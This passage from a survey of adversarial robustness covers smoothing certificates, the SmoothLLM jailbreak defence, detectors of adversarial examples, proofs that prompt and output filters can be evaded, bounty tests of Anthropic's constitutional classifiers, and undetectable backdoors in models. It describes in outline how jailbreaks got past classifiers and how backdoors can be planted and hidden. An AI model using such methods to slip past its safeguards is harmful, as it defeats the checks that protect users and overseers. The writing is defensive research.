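| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet | – | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | ImageNet | – | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
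| Hu and colleagues, 2026 (deterministic) | ImageNet | – | – | 22.4% | – |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 61% | 43% | 22% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | – |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 61.4% | 39.2% | – |
| Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% | – |

Claims of a new record need some care even here. Lei and colleagues say that they beat the 2022 method on ImageNet at every radius, by 5.3 points on average. But they re-ran that method with a weaker classifier and got 61.0% at radius 0.5, compared with the published 71.1%. Measured against the published figures, they are ahead only from radius 1.5 upwards, by two or three points. They tested 500 images and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000, so a lead that small could be due to chance. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via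 Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also reports beating all its baselines on ImageNet, but its 32.7% at radius 1.5 is below the 40.0% that Lei and colleagues had already reached.

These disputes are about who is ahead. No new attack has forced anyone to withdraw the 49% from 2019, and later researchers could build on the same theorem without checking whether it had survived. According to Cohen and colleagues, the progress came because smoothing turns the unsolved problem of robust classification into ordinary supervised learning. The developer only needs a network that does well on random noise, which is an average-case task, and the theorem converts this into a worst-case guarantee. Any advance in handling noisy images then helps, even if it comes from research unrelated to adversarial examples.

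### What the guarantees cost

Certifying is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues timed the diffusion method at almost four minutes with 10,000 noisy copies, and a more elaborate version at 52 minutes. Their own network takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies. Their deeper network, which produced the results in the table, takes 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 copies. A deterministic certificate doesn't need noisy copies.

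Answering without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier answered in 0.15 seconds, although it abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change almost as large as the certified radius, which can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier abstains on an image for which it has a valid certificate.

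Noise also destroys information, so a smoothed classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate alone. With smoothing, its accuracy falls to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. Larger radii need more noise, so a developer has to choose between a wider guarantee and better accuracy on ordinary images. The Lipschitz network is even less accurate on unaltered images. The version with 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 labels only 41.0% of them correctly.

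A robustness score depends heavily on the norm used to measure perturbations. The RobustBench leaderboard's limit of 8 steps per colour value is a radius in the ℓ∞ norm, which counts only the largest single change. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by 8 steps, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change to every value only up to about 2.3 steps each. So the 78.2% in the table isn't a better result than the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network scores on the leaderboard, because the leaderboard's attacker can make changes with a much larger ℓ2 length.

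Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that an ℓ2 radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of values in the input. On a 224×224 colour image, covering changes of up to 8 steps per value would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12, but the diffusion method's certified accuracy is already down to 13.1% at radius 3. Cohen and colleagues give a partial answer: larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so σ and the radius can grow with resolution.

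Interval methods can certify the leaderboard's norm directly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far for networks with ReLU activations, a common type, on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. But a specialised Lipschitz design still does better on CIFAR-10 at the leaderboard's radius.

Certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack, and it can be hard to tell how much of the gap is real. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found gaps of up to 30 percentage points in a system that detects network break-ins. The paper attributes this to a cautious bound based on only 200 noisy copies of each input, and more copies would raise the certified figure. But the attack was also weak, because it was designed on a different model and then transferred.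 Accuracy under attack also left out inputs that the system got wrong before any attack, which certified accuracy counted as failures. The system's true robustness could lie anywhere between the two figures.

Cullen and colleagues object to the word "guarantee" because a certificate shows only that a classifier's answer stays the same for nearby images, not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified everywhere. An adversarial example can also be certified if the attacker has pushed the image far enough into the wrong class. Researchers can check the answer against the true label, but a company that receives an image from a stranger can't. Cullen and colleagues add that publishing the radius helps attackers, who then know where not to search, and they fear that users who hear "guaranteed" will neglect other protections.

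Much of this criticism objects to how people describe certificates. If the attacker is limited to changes of length 0.5 or less, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least 0.5, then the original image would have received the same answer, so the attack achieved nothing. Cullen and colleagues accept this. Their objection applies in full when the attacker can go beyond the radius, for example by rotating the picture. Whether real attackers stay within the radius is a separate question.

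### Certificates for language models

Smoothing does not transfer easily from images to text. A pixel is still valid after a small change in brightness, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, for which Gaussian noise has no clear meaning.

SmoothLLM, which according to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, replaces the noise with typing errors. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the exact statement. If each altered copy independently has a probability α of not producing a jailbreak, the defence holds with probability

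sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it holds only 37% of the time, which is worse than running a single altered copy.

The certificate therefore depends entirely on α, which comes from an assumption. The assumption is that the attacker has added a string to a harmful request, and that the attack always fails once k or more characters of the string have changed. Some jailbreaks are gibberish that stops working after small changes, but others are ordinary persuasive sentences, which a model can probably still understand with a few typing errors.

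*Towards Realistic Guarantees* tested attacks of both kinds and found that their success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. It proposes a milder assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability after k changes, and fits this to the measured success rates. The resulting figure is more believable, but it describes only the attacks in the sample, and an attacker can look for a prompt that better survives character changes. An image certificate doesn't have this gap, because it covers every attack that keeps the change within a given size. By the test for a partial win, SmoothLLM's certificate is closer to a measured result than to a proof.

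Text can have certificates that hold regardless of the attack method. Cullen and colleagues mention work on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Such a certificate could prove that no three edits to a message will get it past a spam filter. It would do little against jailbreaks, because they have no natural limit on edit distance.

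Some language models also accept images, to which small amounts of noise can again be added. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to these models and reports certified robustness to jailbreak-style attacks. The usual procedure would need tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input, which is impractical when a model takes seconds to write an answer. The paper therefore also studies how much the certified radius and accuracy fall with fewer runs.

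Even a sound proof would cover only what its definition counts as a jailbreak. SmoothLLM's certificate relies on an automatic judge, so it doesn't cover harmful answers that the judge fails to flag. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that robustness research on language models has inherited this ambiguity from alignment, where researchers also disagree about what counts as success.

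## Is detecting an attack, or declining to answer, easier than answering correctly?

Certificates for images cover only tiny changes, and certificates against jailbreaks depend on assumptions about the attacker. One way to ask less of the defender is to stop requiring a correct answer. A detector only has to flag that a photograph has been altered, which sounds much easier than classifying what the photograph originally showed.

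In 2017 many researchers were counting on detecting an attack to be easier than answering correctly. Within about a year, seven papers had proposed ten ways to detect adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested all ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and bypassed every one.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. One didn't know there was a detector, one knew everything about it, and one knew its design but had to develop attacks against a copy they built themselves.

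Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One of these, a small network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input, caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods. Against a stronger method, it caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

Against the fully informed attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class, "adversarial", alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the extra class. A fully informed attacker succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger. An attacker who practised on a copy trained on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

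The eleventh class, "adversarial", shows why detection is hard. An informed attacker treats it as one more label to avoid, so the detector has to withstand the same kind of search that defeats the classifier. When the detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner could combine it with the classifier and attack them as a single model.

Other detectors relied on accidents of the data. One used a statistical difference between real and adversarial digits, which existed because the border of a digit image is almost always blank and attacks leave faint marks there. The difference was undetectable on CIFAR-10 photographs. Another checked how closely the network's internal representation of an image resembled those of its training images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the photographs they came from. This detector worked better on digits,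 where an attacker who knew about it had to make changes nearly twice as large, enough that people could begin to notice them.

### A good detector would contain a good classifier

Carlini and Wagner broke the detectors one at a time, which didn't rule out a better one. Tramèr found a general reason to doubt that one would be found. He proved that anyone with a detector robust at radius ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 and at least as accurate under attack.

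A detector succeeds on a photograph if it labels the untouched version correctly and never gives a wrong label within ε of it. The new classifier uses the detector as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that one.
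3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the detector succeeds on a photograph x of a cat, and an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. If the detector accepts x′, it must label x′ "cat", because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x.

The search may come across some other image z before it reaches x. But z can't be far from x, because distances obey the triangle inequality:

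d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted z and never accepts a wrong label within ε of x, so it must have labelled z "cat". The new classifier is therefore correct on every photograph on which the detector succeeds.

Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, because the receiver can look for the nearest valid message.

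Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. However, it also rejects ordinary photographs on which the classifier isn't robust.

The weak point of the argument is the search in step 2. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted image near a given one when the detector is a deep network. The new classifier exists in theory but would take far too long to run. An efficient detector could therefore exist even if no efficient classifier did.

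Tramèr thought this unlikely to help in practice. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and he argued that a lack of data, not computation, seemed to limit classifiers' robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can produce a classifier that is 100% accurate under attack on the training images but far less accurate on new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that more training computation does increase robustness. But Tramèr's classifier uses its extra computation only when classifying inputs, not during training, and he knew of no way to gain robustness from that.

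He then used the theorem to check published claims. Of 14 detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, reportedly had 75% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at radius 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to be robust on handwritten digits at a radius larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

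Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. The check doesn't require a new attack, so a reviewer could have applied it before publication. But it can only give reason to doubt a claim. The robustness claimed for the two detectors that passed was lower than the best classifiers already achieved at half the radius, but those claims could still be false.

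Certified results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Allowing a model to reject images therefore roughly doubled the radius at which a similar accuracy could be certified, a real but modest gain when the radii are so small.

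The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial stickers are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which doesn't obey it. Jailbreaks have no natural radius, so the theorem doesn't settle whether detection can work for language models.

### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Tramèr's detector has to judge each image separately, using a rule the defender fixed before the attack. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the defender act after the attacker. The learner trains a classifier as usual, receives a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs, and only then decides which to answer. In exchange, the attacker can put anything in the batch, with no limit on perturbation size, and knows the training data, the correct labels and the trained classifier.

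In the simplest example, the inputs are numbers, and the right label is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. Suppose the training examples at 5, 6 and 7 are "yes", and those at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 are "no". Everything from 5 to 7 must be "yes", and everything up to 3 or from 9 upwards must be "no". The learner can't know where between 3 and 5 the interval starts, or where between 7 and 9 it ends, so it abstains in those gaps. It therefore makes no errors, whatever the attacker sends. With more training examples, the gaps shrink and the learner abstains on fewer normal inputs.

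The problem gets harder when every training example is labelled "no". This happens in practice, for instance when developers have to build a filter for illegal images without any such images to train on. Suppose there are "no" examples at every whole number from 1 to 10. The "yes" interval could still lie between any two neighbours. If it contains 4.5, an attacker who knows this can send 4.5 a thousand times, and a classifier that always answers "no" will make a thousand errors.

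A learner that sees the whole batch can detect a thousand inputs crowded into a gap with no training examples. It abstains on every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers "no" everywhere else. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. Normal inputs rarely crowd into one gap, because they come from the same source as the training examples.

The learner needs both abstention and the unlabelled batch. If it had to answer every input, the attacker could find one mistake and repeat it indefinitely. If it could abstain but had to choose where before seeing the batch, it would have to abstain on every gap the attacker might use, and therefore on almost every normal input.

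Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to other kinds of rule. After training a classifier, it looks for a rival rule that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs, say more than 5%. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rivals remain. At that point, the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 5% of the test inputs. Otherwise the true rule, which also agrees with the classifier on every training example, would be a remaining rival.

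The guarantee covers both kinds of failure. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of normal inputs that it rejects are each at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

except with probability δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are, which is 2 for intervals. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ set to 1%, the limit is about 7.6%. With a million, it is about 0.9%. Halving it takes roughly four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some kinds of rule no method can avoid this.

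The guarantee sets no such limit on how many hostile inputs the learner rejects. The share of the batch that it rejects is at most the share of normal inputs it would reject plus the share that the attacker has replaced. If every input is hostile, this bound is at least 100%, so a learner that answers nothing satisfies the guarantee. That may be fine for a spam filter, because only the attackers go without an answer, but it's no use to a system that has to act on every input, such as a car's steering.

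The guarantee also assumes that the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a known, limited class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a small share η of inputs, no method can guarantee error and rejection rates much below √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. Large neural networks are so flexible that the formula gives limits above 100% for any realistic amount of data.

Goldwasser and colleagues ran only two small experiments, both on handwritten letters. One test set repeated the classifier's mistakes many times, and the other included capital letters, although the classifier was trained only on lower-case ones. A simple version of the method remained accurate, and most of what it rejected was adversarial or a capital letter.

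Having to wait for a batch makes the check impractical for many uses, but not all. For example, an image platform could answer immediately, run the check once a day, and take down any images it had missed.

### What filters cannot do for every model

Companies often add filters to the language models they offer. A prompt filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that neither kind of filter can protect every possible model.

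The proof for prompt filters uses time-lock puzzles, a tool from cryptography. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors can't speed up. In the best-known version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

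Ball and colleagues imagine an attacker who locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. They construct a model that extracts the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that is much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

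This assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that there are many possible innocent prompts, so that a puzzle can be hidden among them, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. Ball and colleagues defend the speed assumption by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model would also need to be aligned, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the model.

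Their theorem on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but it depends on harm being hard to recognise. In the proof, an answer is harmful if it hides a puzzle whose solution is harmful, and no filter has time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, but they have in mind subtler cases, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

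Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which show only that there are models such filters can't protect. They concede that the model they construct may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that had once looked purely theoretical. The theorems matter most to people who rely on a model they can't inspect. If that model has a backdoor and shares a secret key with the attacker, even a prompt filter slower than the model can fail.

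### What filters have achieved

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address a much narrower problem in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They tried to stop only universal jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reason that people without expertise need detailed help with many steps and can't check the answers they get, so a jailbreak that works on a few questions is much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all of them.

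Their filters are themselves language models. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Sharma and colleagues warn that this estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on the participants' own reports.

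None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues defined as one that gets all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the attackers did extract some harmful information, and nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions. When the standard was about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best report had five answers, and the best participant had six across all their reports.

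One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions, but it relied on a programming error that caused the system to send users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the choice of goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Whether he is right depends on what the attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues describe a project with many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. An attacker who can keep trying, or who is missing only one piece of information, has a much better chance. The questions also varied in difficulty. When an answer needed only half the detail, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

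The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version, designed to block chemical weapons content, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, that test used a stored set of attacks, and the thousands of hours of human attacks had targeted the prototype. In a public challenge in February 2025, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

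Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, began by attacking the earlier design again. Their testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in a new set at half the detail. Each took an average of 27 hours to find. The main weakness was that the output classifier checked the answer without the question, so an answer in disguised language could look harmless. The new design uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and answer together.

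An exchange classifier takes more compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that takes less. In the final version, this check is a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harm in activations the main model already computes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that elicited answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

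| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

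Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail. They did find one vulnerability, but that is too few to measure a rate. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, so even if the final system were no more robust, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system uses less compute is much stronger. It needs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone, and it refused only one request in 2,000 over a month of real traffic.

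A bounty programme can also miss what more skilled attackers would find. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the system with the small classifier either, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic's results are therefore partial wins only in a limited sense. Its filters raised the time and money needed to break the safeguards, but attackers have already found universal jailbreaks for some versions.

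These results are consistent with Ball and colleagues' theorems, which rule out a filter that works for every model, including one that secretly solves puzzles. Anthropic was protecting particular models that it had trained itself. Its filters also have advantages that the theorems exclude, because the probe uses the model's internals and the output check can catch a harmful answer even if the request was well hidden. Instructions for making a weapon are also easier to recognise than a subtly discriminatory business plan. Sharma and colleagues could grade answers automatically against a list of expected technical details, although long, rambling answers sometimes scored too high.

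The two groups also define success differently. Ball and colleagues count a filter as a failure if a single kind of hidden prompt gets past it. Anthropic's researchers tolerated some harmful answers, as long as nobody in a large but limited group of attackers could get nearly all of them. The narrow subject also helped. Few ordinary users ask about nerve agents, so a filter can block even loosely related questions without bothering many people. This would be harder with a topic like software security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

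### Passing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. Classifiers for such a model have to cover subjects that many people legitimately work on, so frequent refusals would make the model much less useful. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

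This is a form of abstention that makes false alarms less disruptive. A biology student whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. The developer can therefore use a more sensitive filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the cybersecurity classifiers block anyway. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only this margin, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

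Before the release, testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

The first serious dispute was about a much smaller bypass. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

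Anthropic then tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. It classed the bypass as minor because the researchers had gained nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison. The safeguards hadn't failed by the standard of "no universal jailbreak", but the government was evidently applying a different standard. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to use in a real attack, and how easy they are to find.

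Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. By contrast, a later update to the biology filter, in August, reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still doesn't recommend its Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

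Users also need to know when the system has abstained. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards against one further use, developing advanced AI models. Researchers whose requests triggered them could receive weaker help without being told. After complaints, Anthropic made these switches visible too. Attackers can then see when the filter has caught them and adjust their next attempt, but when a switch is hidden, honest users rely on an answer that is worse than they think.

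A fallback is only as safe as the weaker model that answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Both models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. The system refuses some requests without a fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

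## Can a hidden backdoor be removed without being found?

The filters in the previous section are mostly designed to catch bad inputs, on the assumption that the model itself is sound. A company that downloads a model, or pays someone else to train it, can't safely assume this, because the trainer may have planted a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the trainer has a secret key for changing any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The trainer can sell this service to applicants.

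The obvious precaution is to inspect the model for backdoors before using it. Researchers have published many detectors, but attackers have kept finding ways around them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for some models, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient detector can find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Their results depend on what the inspector can see. If the inspector can only send inputs and read the outputs, a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Software companies use these signatures to prove that an update is theirs. For anyone without the secret signing key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. Even someone who has seen many working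 triggers can't make a new one.

An inspector who can read the parameters might notice the signature check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a stronger theorem for this case, but it covers only simple models, namely random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing whether the numbers were tampered with, even with all the parameters and the training data.

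Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certificates. If a trainer can backdoor a robust training algorithm in this way, every input to the resulting classifier has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from a robust one. A valid certificate would be such a test, so no efficient method could certify honestly trained classifiers either. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies the smoothed classifier, not the network itself.

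Several papers from 2026 extend these results. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the 2022 construction into working code. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor the kind of pretrained image classifiers that people download. Their backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three standard detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing. They also prove, again under a hardness assumption, that no efficient detector can do much better. However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose parameters contain added noise, not with the original.

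Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, with some restrictions on the later layers. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently.

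Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

### Asking the model about other inputs

The bank needs decisions that the trainer can't manipulate, but it doesn't need to know whether its model has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a possible backdoor without detecting it to washing hands. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

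The 2022 paper had already considered some ways of neutralising a backdoor without detecting it. One was to train the model a little further, but the signature backdoors can survive this, and Choudhary and colleagues also found it unreliable. Another was to make the trainer prove cryptographically that the training was honest. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and would take considerably more work than the training itself. Randomized smoothing can help if the defender knows how much a trigger changes the input. But a trainer who wants to control the answer to one particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, including the noisy copies that smoothing relies on.

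Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead run the model on random inputs that may be far from the one in question. The idea, called random self-reduction, dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists used it to correct faulty programs.

Suppose the true answer for a pair of whole numbers is 3x₁ + 5x₂, and that all arithmetic is modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The defender knows that the function is linear but not that its coefficients are 3 and 5. The model is right on 99% of inputs, but the attacker has made it answer 0 for x = (10, 20), where the right answer is 29. The defender finds the right answer as follows:

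1. Draw a random pair b, say (7, 4).
2. Ask the model about x + b, which is (17, 24), and x + 2b, which is (24, 28). Suppose it answers correctly, with 70 and 10.
3. Double the first answer and subtract the second: 2 × 70 − 10 = 130, which is 29 modulo 101.
4. Repeat with new random pairs and take the most common result.

This works because a linear function changes by the same amount with every step along a line. If that amount is c, the two answers are f(x) + c and f(x) + 2c, and so

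f(x) = 2f(x + b) − f(x + 2b)

x + b and x + 2b are each equally likely to be any possible input, whatever x the attacker chose. Each query therefore has only a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and a round fails at most 2% of the time. The most common result of nine rounds is wrong less than once in a million times. The model almost never receives x, so the trigger has almost no chance to work. To defeat this defence, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which the defender would notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

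As with randomized smoothing, average-case accuracy is enough for a worst-case guarantee, but here the average is over all inputs, not just those near x.

### How much structure the defence needs

The same method works for polynomials. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, gives the version for whole-number arithmetic like the example above. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on a random line through x and calculates the one polynomial in a single variable that fits the answers. Each round succeeds at least two-thirds of the time if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, which is one in 12 for a cubic.

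The defence is harder with real numbers, which most machine learning uses, because the inputs usually lie in a limited region and x + 2b may fall outside it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore devised a way to draw two points on a line with x, each of which, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. In many dimensions, these points tend to be far from x, so a small error in the model's answers grows as the defender extends the line back to x. With n dimensions, the guarantee holds only if the model is about 20n times as precise on most inputs as the final answer has to be, or 2,000 times for a model with 100 input features.

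The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs only a few labelled examples to check the model's accuracy. Learning the linear function from scratch takes more examples as n grows. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined method reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer for a chosen input up or down.

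For polynomials, the error can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ. That factor is 729 million for a cubic in 100 variables, ignoring constants, so the model would have to be almost perfectly accurate on most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

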